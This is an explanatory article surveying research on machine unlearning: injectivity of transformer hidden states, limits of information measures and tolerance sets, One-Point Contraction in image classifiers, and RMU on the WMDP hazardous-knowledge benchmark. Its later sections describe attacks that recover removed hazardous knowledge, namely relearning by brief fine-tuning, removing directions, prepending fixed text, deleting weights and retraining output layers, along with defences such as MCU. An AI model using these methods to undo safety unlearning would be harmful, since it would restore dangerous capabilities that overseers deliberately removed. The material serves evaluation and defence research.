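The "dog" prompts are not especially well separated. The mixed prompts include near-duplicates, and the closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected were mostly code snippets that differed only in blank lines at the end. In an unlearning audit, a state's nearest neighbour may therefore reveal more about formatting than about facts.

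Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, uses injectivity to recover a prompt from its hidden states, one token at a time from left to right. Each state depends only on the current token and those before it, so once SipIt has recovered the earlier tokens, it can run the model on candidates for the next one until it finds the one that produces the matching state. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 small's states in an average of 28 seconds, compared with about 65 minutes when it tried candidates in random order. SipIt needs the states at every position. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

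SipIt recovers the prompt, whether or not the model contains the answer. It would recover "Ana was born in" just as well from a model that had never encountered Ana's birthplace.

### Rounding and long prompts

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, and *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) shows that a transformer with limited precision can distinguish only finitely many inputs of a given length. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or almost 17 bits per token, so it has more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible states. Some of those prompts must therefore have exactly the same last-token state, though nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish and nobody is likely to come across a matching pair.

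Coarser rounding makes collisions easy to find. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. At the usual 16 bits, and after rounding the states to 8 bits, no two prompts had identical states. After rounding to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deepest layers. Von Strauss rounded the states only after the model had computed them, so the model itself never merged those prompts. An auditor who saved states in 4 bits could therefore find exact matches in a model that had forgotten nothing. (Rounding the weights is different. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and still found no collisions.)

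Von Strauss also divided the distance between two states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differed. For the least separated pairs, this ratio fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, probably in part because two unrelated texts differ at most positions, so longer prompts have more differences to divide by. The distance between nearest neighbours, relative to the typical magnitude of a state, stayed fairly stable.

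### Unlearning should not create exact matches either

Neither paper covers unlearning, but the proof that training preserves injectivity also applies to unlearning by gradient ascent. Gradient ascent replaces η with −η, and the determinant above contains only η², so its value at θ = 0 is unchanged.

Other methods need a more general argument. Suppose two prompts have distinct states in the original model, and the developer performs a whole unlearning run with step size η. If the unlearning loss is real-analytic, the squared distance between the two states after the run is a real-analytic function of η. The distance is positive at η = 0, where the run changes nothing, so it can be zero only at isolated step sizes. It follows that, for all but countably many step sizes, the original weights that would lead to a collision form a set of measure zero. The argument allows losses that refer to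 the original model, as NPO's does, or act on hidden states, as RMU's does. It also holds if the developer freezes any of the layers, because frozen weights keep their values.

Von Strauss notes that such proofs do not cover some common training practices, including gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, and low-precision arithmetic. These practices remove the guarantee, but that does not make collisions likely.

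An exact test would therefore put each input in a set of its own for the original model, the unlearned model and the retrained reference. The earlier example, where the collapsed model puts all four people at exactly (9, 9), is idealised, because a method that drives many inputs towards one vector leaves them close together but not identical.

Comparing only part of the state doesn't help. In the earlier example, the never-taught model has a city code of exactly 0 for everyone. A real model might have 0.013 for Ana and −0.008 for Ben, even though neither number has anything to do with where they were born. The parameter choices in the proof can separate each pair of prompts in any single coordinate, so the theorem also holds for any coordinate chosen in advance. A tester who chooses a direction after seeing the states can always make two of them match by choosing one at right angles to their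 difference, so such a match is not evidence of forgetting.

Comparing exact outputs also fails. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change extends the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities. So even a model that never learned where Ana and Cleo were born will almost surely give slightly different probabilities for the two questions.

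### Why Shannon information cannot measure forgetting

It may seem better to ask how much information the state contains about the answer. The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information,

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where Z is the state, Y is the correct answer, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If the measure were zero, nobody could infer anything about the answer from the state.

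Injectivity makes this measure useless for comparing the models. The state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the correct answer, because Ana was born in Rome whether or not the model has learned it. So H(Y | Z) = 0, and

I(Z; Y) = H(Y).

With twelve equally common cities, the result is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, for every model whose states are all distinct. The taught model, the unlearned model, the retrained reference and a network with random weights all get this score.

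Mutual information allows any method of reading the state, including a complete table that matches each person's state with the correct city. In that case, the knowledge is in the table. In the earlier example, a table from name codes to cities extracts the full 1 bit even from the never-taught model. The collapsed model scores zero only while its states are exactly equal. If they differ even in the sixth decimal place, the score returns to 1 bit.

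Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. This is true of the information in the prompt, but an unlearning audit has to determine whether the model itself supplies the answer. A useful measure has to limit which decoders can read the model's state. For example, the tester can train a simple probe on some people and test it on others, whose cities it cannot have memorised. Alternatively, the tester can ignore differences between states smaller than a chosen distance, as InversionView does. The results of audits that split mutual information into parts also depend on which decoders their estimators allow.

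### What a tolerance guarantees

Let the output be the log-odds of "Rome" over "Oslo", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the later layers are L-Lipschitz, meaning that they can increase a distance by at most a factor of L. If we allow a tolerance of ε, so that Ana's and Cleo's states are at most ε apart at every position that later layers read, their log-odds can differ by at most Lε.

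To answer both questions well, the model needs high log-odds for Rome with Ana and low log-odds with Cleo. Splitting the available difference equally between them gives the best average probability of a correct answer:

average ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−Lε/2)).

With ε = 0.1 and L = 4, the log-odds differ by at most 0.4, and the average is at most 55%. With ε = 0, the average is at most 50%, as it was for identical states.

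L is hard to find for a real model. Multiplying the worst cases layer by layer gives very large values. If each of the 16 layers above the middle of Llama-3.1-8B could double a distance, and nothing after them stretched it further, L would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Guaranteeing the same 55% would then require an ε of about 0.000006. The closest states that Nikolaou and colleagues found at that layer were 0.129 apart, about 20,000 times as far, so each of their prompts would again be alone in its set.

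A local estimate is less pessimistic. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* uses the approximation that a small change δ in the state shifts the predicted probabilities by ½ δᵀFδ nats on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. In Mistral-7B, 128 directions accounted for over 99% of the measured sensitivity. Across ten models, k directions out of d accounted for roughly √(k/d) of the distance between neighbouring prompts, which is about 18% for 128 out of 4,096. Most of the distance between two prompts may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions, and a tolerance weighted by F would account for this.

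However, the evidence for those 128 directions is limited. It comes from 200 sample gradients, which can span at most 200 directions, and different halves of the sample gave different directions. The formula also applies only to small changes. Removing all 128 directions from the state changed Mistral-7B's predictions by just 0.06 nats.

L and F describe the current later layers, which fine-tuning can change. Suppose unlearning has brought the four people's states to within 0.1 of one another but left a faint trace of their birthplaces. One coordinate is +0.05 for Ana and Ben and −0.05 for Cleo and Dov, and the output layer multiplies it by 4 to get the log-odds of Rome over Oslo. The model gives each person's correct city a probability of 55%. An attacker then fine-tunes only the output layer on Ana and Cleo, which raises the multiplier to 100. The log-odds become +5 and −5, and the probability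 of the correct city rises to 99.3% for all four people, including Ben and Dov, whom the attacker never trained on. The hidden states have not changed, so all four people are still in the same tolerance set.

This attack would have failed if the states had been identical, but the theorem implies that gradient-based unlearning almost never makes them identical. If verification instead accepts states that differ by less than some tolerance, its guarantee holds only until someone retrains those layers, as a relearning attack does.

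## Image classifiers: collapsing the forgotten class to one point

Gradient-based unlearning almost never makes two hidden states identical, but it can push them close together. One-Point Contraction, an unlearning method for image classifiers, deliberately drives the hidden states of all forgotten images towards a single point. Jung, Jung and colleagues introduced the method in *OPC* in July 2025, and the third version of the paper, released in August 2026, is titled *One-Point Contraction*. They argue that other methods leave the forgotten classes separate inside the network, while contraction erases them.

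### Undoing unlearning with a linear map

Let f₀(x) be the last hidden state of the original network, which the head turns into a prediction, and let f_u(x) be the same state after unlearning. Jung and colleagues' diagnostic, Feature Mapping Recovery, finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖f₀(x) − W f_u(x)‖²

over a set of held-out images, none of them from the forget set. They then compute W f_u(x) for each forgotten image and pass the result to the original head. If the head names the correct class again, the unlearned state still contains enough to identify it. The fit takes about six seconds.

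The held-out images probably include other pictures of the forgotten classes, because Jung and colleagues train a new head on the same images and their labels in a companion test. A head can't learn to predict a class without examples of it.

The 2026 version applies the diagnostic to 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. Jung and colleagues report that accuracy on the forgotten images returned to within 5 to 15% of the original. The 2025 version gives figures for individual methods, using ResNet-18 classifiers made to forget three of ten classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from less than 9% to between 86.6% and 99.4%. The original network's accuracy was 99.4%.

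Jung and colleagues conclude that current methods only apply an invertible linear distortion, replacing each state z with Az. Like doubling or rotating the states, this doesn't change which inputs share a state, but it can change tolerance sets. In the example of the four people, multiplying the city code by 0.01 would leave Ana's and Cleo's codes only 0.04 apart. A tester using a threshold of 0.5 on that code would think the two codes had merged, but anyone could separate them by multiplying by 100.

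The diagnostic also "recovers" knowledge from networks that never had it. In the 2025 version, networks retrained without the forgotten classes reached 70.3% on those classes in CIFAR-10 and 88.4% in SVHN. The original head and the fitted map must have supplied the missing knowledge, using general visual features from the retrained network. Only the excess over the retrained network's score is evidence that knowledge remains after unlearning. That excess is at least 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but only 3 for one method on SVHN.

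### Why forgotten classes stay separate

In a well-trained classifier, the last hidden states of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the head's weights for that class point towards the average. Gao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly breaks this alignment for the forgotten class, whose images still form a cluster. They prove that, in an idealised network whose class averages stay fixed, one form of gradient ascent turns the head's weights for the forgotten class to point in exactly the opposite direction.

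Changing only the head is enough to pass an output test. When Gao and colleagues trained only the head of a CIFAR-10 network with random labels for one class, accuracy fell to 0% on that class and stayed at 93.4% on the others. When they trained the whole network this way, a linear probe still identified the forgotten class 92.5% of the time, almost as often as in the original network.

Images of a class that the network knows well are already close together, so a tight cluster of images from the forgotten class is not a sign of forgetting. A tester who relies on shared states has to check whether those images have merged with images of other classes.

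Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on CIFAR-10 networks that had forgotten the class "airplane". It identified 98.2% of airplanes in the original network and 45.1% in the retrained one. In four unlearned networks that almost never classified airplanes correctly, the probe still identified between 70.2% and 83.4% of them. In a fifth, unlearned with SCRUB, it identified 46.0%, close to the retrained network, although comparing the two networks' hidden states directly still showed a large difference. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports even higher probe scores for a vision transformer, a larger type of image network. After unlearning by negative gradient, the network's accuracy was at most 5.3% on whichever CIFAR-10 class it had forgotten, but probes scored between 92.5% and 98.7%.

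Probe scores for retrained networks vary widely. Gao and colleagues reported 77% for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, while Yong and colleagues reported 45% with the same type of network. Differences in training and in the probes presumably explain the gap. A score of 70% could therefore suggest leftover knowledge when compared with Yong's figure but not with Gao's, so testers need to probe a retrained network in exactly the same way as the unlearned one.

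Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, intervened in the hidden states instead of reading them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to find 20 features specific to birds. For each of these features, they changed the unlearned value to

h_unl + 10 · (h_orig − h_unl),

where h_orig is the feature's value in the original network. They then ran the remaining layers. In networks unlearned with three of the methods, this restored accuracy on birds to 100% at each of the three layers they tested. It also restored 95.7% to 99.6% in a network retrained without birds from a pretrained checkpoint.

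Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods they tested only suppress knowledge, and that even retraining leaves features from pretraining in place. But the bird signal in this test comes from the original network, at ten times the difference, so a restored answer shows that the later layers still respond to the signal but doesn't show that the unlearned network produces it.

Their clearest case of deletion is EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them without the forgotten class. It gave 0% after restoration at every layer. Yet when Jung and colleagues (2025) reset and retrained the last three layers of ResNet-18, feature mapping recovered 96.4%. The networks differ, but a likely explanation is that the layers below still compute the old features, which the retrained layers can't use.

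### Contraction towards the origin

One-Point Contraction minimises the sum of two terms:

L = (classification loss on retained images) + λ · (average of ‖m(x)‖ over forgotten images).

Here m(x) is the head's vector of class scores, and λ sets the strength of the contraction. In the 2025 experiments on forgetting CIFAR-10 and SVHN classes, λ was 0.7.

The network turns scores into probabilities by p_i = exp(m_i) / Σ_j exp(m_j). If all the scores are zero, each of the C classes gets probability 1/C, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is log C. Jung and colleagues prove that when the score vector has length at most r, the entropy is greater than

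log(1 + (C − 1) · exp(−r√(C/(C − 1)))).

This bound approaches log C as r approaches zero. For a score vector of length r, the most confident prediction has one score higher than each of the others by r√(C/(C − 1)). With ten classes, a score vector of length 1 can't give any class a probability above 24%, and one of length 0.1 can't give any class more than 11%. A hidden state at the origin therefore produces a uniform prediction, provided the head has no bias terms.

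The method does well on ordinary output tests. The contracted CIFAR-10 network never identified the forgotten classes correctly, and it correctly classified 93.1% of new images from the other classes, compared with 91.7% for the retrained network.

The 2025 version also tests gradient inversion, an attack that searches for an image whose training gradient matches a given one. Jung and colleagues gave the attacker the true gradient for a forgotten image. The attack reconstructed recognisable images from nearly every network except the contracted one, though they show these results only as pictures, without a score. It also worked on the retrained network, which was never trained on the images, so success shows that an image can be recovered from its gradient, not that the network retained it. Contraction blocks part of this leak because the gradient for the head's weights is the prediction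 error multiplied by the hidden state, so it shrinks to zero as the hidden state does.

Jung and colleagues also report, in the 2026 version, that contraction resists relearning attacks. Vanishing gradients could also explain some of that resistance, because the head learns little from an image whose state is close to zero.

### How completely the classes merge

If all forgotten images had the same state, they would all get the same label, so accuracy on them could be no higher than the share of the most common forgotten class. For three equally common CIFAR-10 classes, this limit is 33.3%. For SVHN, where the forgotten classes are the digits 0, 1 and 2, the limit is about 47.2%, the share of images that show a 1. A third experiment removed 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, so the limit is 5%. The table compares these limits with the accuracies that Jung and colleagues recovered in 2025.

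| Dataset | Limit if fully merged | Contracted, new head | Contracted, feature map | Retrained, new head | Retrained, feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 45.0% | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| SVHN | 47.2% | 47.2% | 51.3% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 5.0% | 31.8% | 33.0% | 70.7% | 71.0% |

Contraction makes the forgotten classes much harder to recover than retraining does. But the classes have not fully merged. Feature mapping exceeds the limit on all three datasets, and on TinyImageNet both tests recover more than six times as much as a complete merger would allow. (Jung and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result for feature mapping as near 30%, or chance, but their own table gives 45.0%.)

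The new heads' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN matches the limit almost exactly, which suggests that each head gave every forgotten image the same label. That label must have been one of the forgotten classes, or the accuracy would have been zero. The CIFAR-10 head also classified 99.2% of the retained images correctly, so the network still distinguishes forgotten images from retained ones, even though this head could not tell the forgotten classes apart. If a developer contracted only one class, the method would mark that class rather than hide it, because its images would be easy to recognise by their tiny hidden states.

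Contraction does more than shrink the states, which would not be enough to merge them because an attacker could scale them up again. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores overall scale, was 0.10 between the original and contracted networks, compared with 0.54 between the original and retrained ones. On SVHN, contraction also disturbed the states it was supposed to preserve. Similarity to the original network on retained images was 0.58, compared with 0.90 for the retrained network, although accuracy on the retained classes remained high.

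### Which layers collapse

The contraction term acts on the scores, and small scores do not guarantee small hidden states. ResNet-18's head converts the last hidden state, which has 512 numbers, into ten scores, so the state can vary in at least 502 independent directions without changing any score. Yong and colleagues use directions like these to prove that different internal vectors can produce matching outputs. Jung and colleagues point out that the head can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, but this only shows that small states give small scores.

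Their own training-free experiment shows that a classifier can lose accuracy on forgotten classes without merging the hidden states of their images. They left every layer below the head unchanged and calculated new head weights to bring the scores of forgotten images as close to zero as possible. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes fell to 0.4%, while all the hidden states stayed exactly the same. The merging in the table therefore happened to result from training, and a tester would have to measure it again for each new network.

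The 2025 measurements cover only the last hidden state and the scores. Images that merge there may still be separate one layer earlier, where an attacker with access to the weights could attach a new head. Comparisons with a retrained network may not reveal this. When Yong and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks at four depths, even the original network had a similarity of about 0.9 to the retrained one at the first three. Most of the methods differed clearly only at the last layer. One of them, POUR-P, changes nothing before that layer, so it leaves in place anything the earlier layers encoded about airplanes.

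Other researchers have tried to extend forgetting to intermediate layers. *Erase at the Core* (2026) attaches extra modules to these layers and applies a forgetting loss at each one, which makes the layers much less similar to the original network's. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (2024) introduces a method that collapses the forgotten features, then realigns the retained ones. The paper also reports that many earlier methods leave substantial information in intermediate layers.

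### Should a model forget more than retraining would?

Jung and colleagues found that a retrained network produces shorter hidden states and less certain predictions for unfamiliar classes than for familiar ones. It does not send the unfamiliar classes to one point, since a new head can still distinguish most of them. Contraction takes both effects much further than the retrained reference does.

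In the 2026 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues defend the overshoot as "efficacy-prioritized" unlearning, which puts forgetting ahead of imitating a retrained network. They argue that forgotten data should become useless to the network, and that copying a retrained network often fails to achieve this because the retrained network still handles the data well. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *ESC* that users want their personal knowledge erased completely. The 2025 version of Jung and colleagues' paper adds that retraining can take little compute when a network starts from pretrained weights, so a method that only approximates retraining has little purpose.

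This defence is reasonable for removing a capability, but it works badly for deleting individual records. In another 2025 experiment, Jung and colleagues removed a random 10% of the SVHN training images. The retrained network classified 92.9% of the removed images correctly because it had learned to recognise digits from the remaining images. The contracted network classified only 7.5% of them correctly, yet its accuracy on new images was 92.6%, about the same as the retrained network's.

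The contracted network fails on the removed images but succeeds on similar new ones, so it must be able to tell them apart. It therefore contains information about which images someone asked to delete, which is what a privacy request is meant to remove. This is an inference from the accuracies, and the paper's privacy test only weakly supports it. An attack that tries to detect training images scored 0.607 on the contracted network and 0.583 on the retrained one, a difference that Jung and colleagues consider insignificant.

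Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, make the case for matching the retrained network's hidden states as well as its predictions. Their concern is what happens when someone trains the network further. Suppose a developer updates only the head, using one image x_i and step size η. The scores for any other image x then change by

−η · (f(x) · f(x_i)) · g_i,

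where f is the last hidden state and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores for x_i. The change depends on the dot product of the two states. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore diverge after a single step if their dot products differ.

The formula shows that contraction makes the forgotten class hard to relearn. If x_i is a forgotten image whose state is close to zero, all its dot products are also close to zero, so the step changes almost nothing. A retrained network, by contrast, would start to learn the class. This hinders an attacker, but it equally hinders an owner who later gets permission to use the data.

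Dolgova and colleagues also prove that erasing features may not be enough to match retraining. In their constructed example, the full dataset contains a simple shortcut that always predicts the label, and a more complex pattern that points one way in the retained data and the opposite way in the forget set. They scale the pattern so that the two groups cancel out, and the original network learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the pattern becomes useful, so the retrained network learns it and relies on it far more than on the shortcut. Collapsing the forgotten examples could not produce this new feature. The forget set can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the data, but only if the pattern is correspondingly stronger in its examples. This may rarely be true of real data.

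In experiments on real images, they removed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training data, applied eight unlearning methods (not including One-Point Contraction), and trained new heads to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3%, while a network unlearned with random labels reached 75.5%. Accuracy tended to be lower when an unlearned network lacked more of the retrained network's features. The original network, which had forgotten nothing, scored 89.7%, so a test like this can reveal damage from unlearning but can't show that a network has forgotten anything.

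## Hazardous knowledge: steering many inputs to one vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) applies the idea of a collapse to language models. It pulls the states of hazardous text towards a random vector, whereas One-Point Contraction pulls the states of forgotten images towards the origin. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge. Researchers still use both. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU on this test and reports that the new method scores lower on the hazardous questions.

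### The benchmark and the first scores

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover material close to dangerous knowledge, such as its precursors and components, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the sensitive ones.

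The unlearning method trains on a forget set of biology papers and passages from software repositories on topics related to the questions, but never on the questions. Its retain set is Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

An early version of their paper describes CUT, a forerunner of RMU. The table gives CUT's scores on two open models. The last column shows MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

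| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

RMU does about as well. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The unlearned model scored 29.9% on biology, compared with 64.4% for the original in their set-up, and its MMLU score fell by only one point.

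CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only slightly, but the model did much worse on the questions about virology and computer security, which are close to the hazardous knowledge being removed. It kept its scores in college biology and computer science. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes introductory knowledge it should have kept.

### Shift and collapse

RMU chooses one layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B), draws a random vector u of length 1, and fixes a scale c. Let z₁, …, z_m be the hidden states at that layer for m tokens of hazardous text, each a list of d numbers. The forget loss is their average squared distance from the target cu:

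L_forget = (1/(md)) · Σ_j ‖z_j − cu‖².

The retain loss is the average squared distance between the current and original states on ordinary text. Training minimises L_forget + α · L_retain, where α is a positive coefficient, and changes only one set of weights in each of layers 5, 6 and 7.

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget loss into two terms. If z̄ is the average of the m states, then

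L_forget = (1/d) · ‖z̄ − cu‖² + (1/(md)) · Σ_j ‖z_j − z̄‖².

The first term measures how far the average state is from the target, and the second measures how widely the states spread around their average. Reducing the first term shifts all the states together, which does not change which inputs the model can distinguish. That changes only if the states collapse, which requires reducing the second term.

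The shift can account for most of the loss. In the taught model from the earlier example, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov have the states (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, −2) and (4, −2). If the target is (9, 9), the average squared distance from it is 128.5, of which 123.25 comes from the shift and 5.25 from the spread. Suppose training adds (6.5, 9) to every state, giving (7.5, 11), (8.5, 11), (9.5, 7) and (10.5, 7). The loss falls by 96%. All four city codes are now positive, so the network answers "Rome" for everyone and is right half the time, the same as guessing. But the distances between the four states have not changed, and subtracting (6.5, 9) from each state would restore the original answers.

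CUT's loss contains no pressure to collapse at all. For each hazardous input, its target is the input's own original state plus a multiple of a "control vector", the difference between the model's states for a prompt that calls it a novice in a subject and one that calls it an expert. Training picks the control vector at random from a small set, so the loss is lowest when every input moves by the same average vector. That would be a pure shift. CUT still brought biology scores almost down to chance, which suggests that a model can fail the benchmark without merging any inputs. (This is an inference from the loss. Li and colleagues did not measure how far the states spread.)

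### How the knowledge survives

The original model is g(h(x)), where h is the layers up to the seventh and g is all the layers above. RMU replaces h with an edited version, h′, and leaves g unchanged. In the original Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues could not read correct answers until about layer 19. Much of the computation that produces an answer therefore seems to happen in layers that RMU doesn't change.

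For ordinary text, the retain loss keeps h′(x) close to h(x), so g gives its usual output. For hazardous text, h′(x) moves towards cu, an input that g never received in training, and the model produces gibberish. The edited layers act as a detector because they have to treat the two kinds of text differently. Łucki and colleagues describe an RMU model as adding noise to its own hidden states once it detects a hazardous topic. If something prevents detection or removes the noise, g receives its usual input and can give its old answer.

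Łucki and colleagues tried several ways to recover the biology answers. They compared RMU with NPO and with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test on the biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from hidden states | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Brief further training | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
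| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| A fixed text before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a few weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

RMU did best when Łucki and colleagues only read the hidden states. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the states of an earlier layer, and its accuracy was not much above chance at any layer. But RMU did worst on all four tests that intervened in the model or its input. The logit lens result was misleading because a large vector added to every state can hide the answer from this test without removing it.

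The interventions are very unlikely to have supplied the answers. At each layer, Łucki and colleagues removed the same direction for all 1,273 questions. The text they placed before each question was also the same. Deleting weights adds no knowledge of biology. The further training in the table used five texts from the forget set, which might have taught the model something, but training on ten texts from the retain set, which contain none of the hazardous material, raised RMU's score to 61.6%.

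The recovery from removing one direction per layer is also evidence about how complete the collapse was. If every hazardous token had produced exactly the vector cu at layer 7, no correction above that layer could have brought back the answers. So either the states still differed after a common shift, or the correction in layers 5 and 6 stopped them from merging. Neither Łucki and colleagues nor Shkabrii and colleagues report the two terms of the forget loss separately, which would help decide between these explanations.

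Suppose a tester examined this model at layer 7 and found thousands of hazardous inputs in one tolerance set. Even if correct, this finding would not be evidence that the knowledge was gone, because the later layers have the same weights as in the original model. It would show only that little about the question reaches those layers while the detector responds.

Łucki and colleagues' recovery of hazardous knowledge had limits. They scored the option to which the model gave the highest probability. With some of the added texts, the model picked the right options but could not hold a conversation. With others, it conversed normally but was often wrong and overconfident. RMU is also intended for closed models, where an attacker can only send prompts, whereas most of these tests require access to the weights. NPO resisted recovery better than RMU, even though its loss refers only to output probabilities,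 but it lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, attribute the fragility to the directions in which unlearning moves the hidden states. They recorded output vectors inside every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous text and used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning moved the vectors mainly along these directions. Training the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material moved them back, often reversing more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions but much less along the minor ones.

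The pattern follows from a simplified model in which the states respond linearly to small changes in the weights. Let σ_k² be the variance along direction k. Unlearning then produces an average squared change roughly proportional to σ_k², and T steps of further training reverse a fraction

1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · T),

where a is a positive constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time an attacker has undone 95% of the change along the first, only 3% of the change along the second has gone.

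The proof applies less well to RMU than to other methods because it models the steering target as small noise, while RMU's target is a fixed vector whose length the developer chooses. The measurements are better evidence, because Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with RMU, NPO and gradient ascent.

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions and the direction of the average state from each state before computing the loss, so changes along these directions no longer reduce it. To test MCU, they made a model unlearn a set of questions, trained it again on material for 80% of them, and measured its accuracy on the rest. The table gives accuracy on these held-out questions before and after this second training. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

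| Method | Cyber, before | Cyber, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

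CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. MLP Breaking replaces RMU's random target with a loss that turns each layer's feed-forward outputs away from their original directions.

On its own, MCU improves RMU by only about one point, which could be chance because there are only about 41 held-out questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology. Combined with CIR, MCU lowers the recovered score by seven to eight points for RMU and three to six for MLP Breaking. Combining CIR with an older technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, worked better than adding MCU for MLP Breaking in cybersecurity (28.5% after the attack) and for RMU in biology (33.0%), although the model in biology lost more general knowledge.

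A control experiment supports the explanation most directly. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of directions in each run but chose them differently. In cybersecurity, the recovered score was 31.6% after removing the dominant directions, 36.9% after removing middling ones and 37.6% after removing random ones. Leaving the average state in place worsened the biology result from 26.4% to 35.4% but hardly affected cybersecurity. A shift of the average may therefore be especially easy to undo, at least in some cases.

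These results also show a weakness in tolerance sets, though Xiao and colleagues do not discuss such sets. Ordinary distance depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. If unlearning brings states together along those directions, a tester will find a large tolerance set even when directions with less variance still separate the inputs. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation in the original model would give those directions more weight, but it would also magnify differences that don't affect the output.

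### Independence from the next token

For a model to forget, its hazardous states must contain no information about which token comes next, but they need not be merged, as the never-taught model in the earlier example showed. Shkabrii and colleagues base an unlearning method called PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token) on this weaker requirement. It acts on the last layer's states, from which the model predicts the next token.

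PINT measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Take m positions in the forget set, with states z₁, …, z_m and true next tokens x₁, …, x_m. Build two tables of similarities:

K_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / (2σ²)), and L_ij = 1 if x_i = x_j, otherwise 0.

Here σ is a fixed width that determines how close two states must be to count as similar. Then

HSIC = (1/m²) · tr(K H L H),

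where H is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. HSIC is large when similar states tend to precede the same token. With these two tables, it equals

Σ_v p_v² · ‖μ_v − μ‖²,

where p_v is the share of positions followed by token v, μ_v is the average state before v, and μ is the average of all the states. (These averages are taken after a transformation under which the squared distance between states i and j is 2 − 2K_ij.) In the example, HSIC is zero if the states that precede "Rome" have the same distribution as those that precede "Oslo". PINT minimises HSIC on the forget set, multiplied by a strength λ, plus a retain loss like RMU's.

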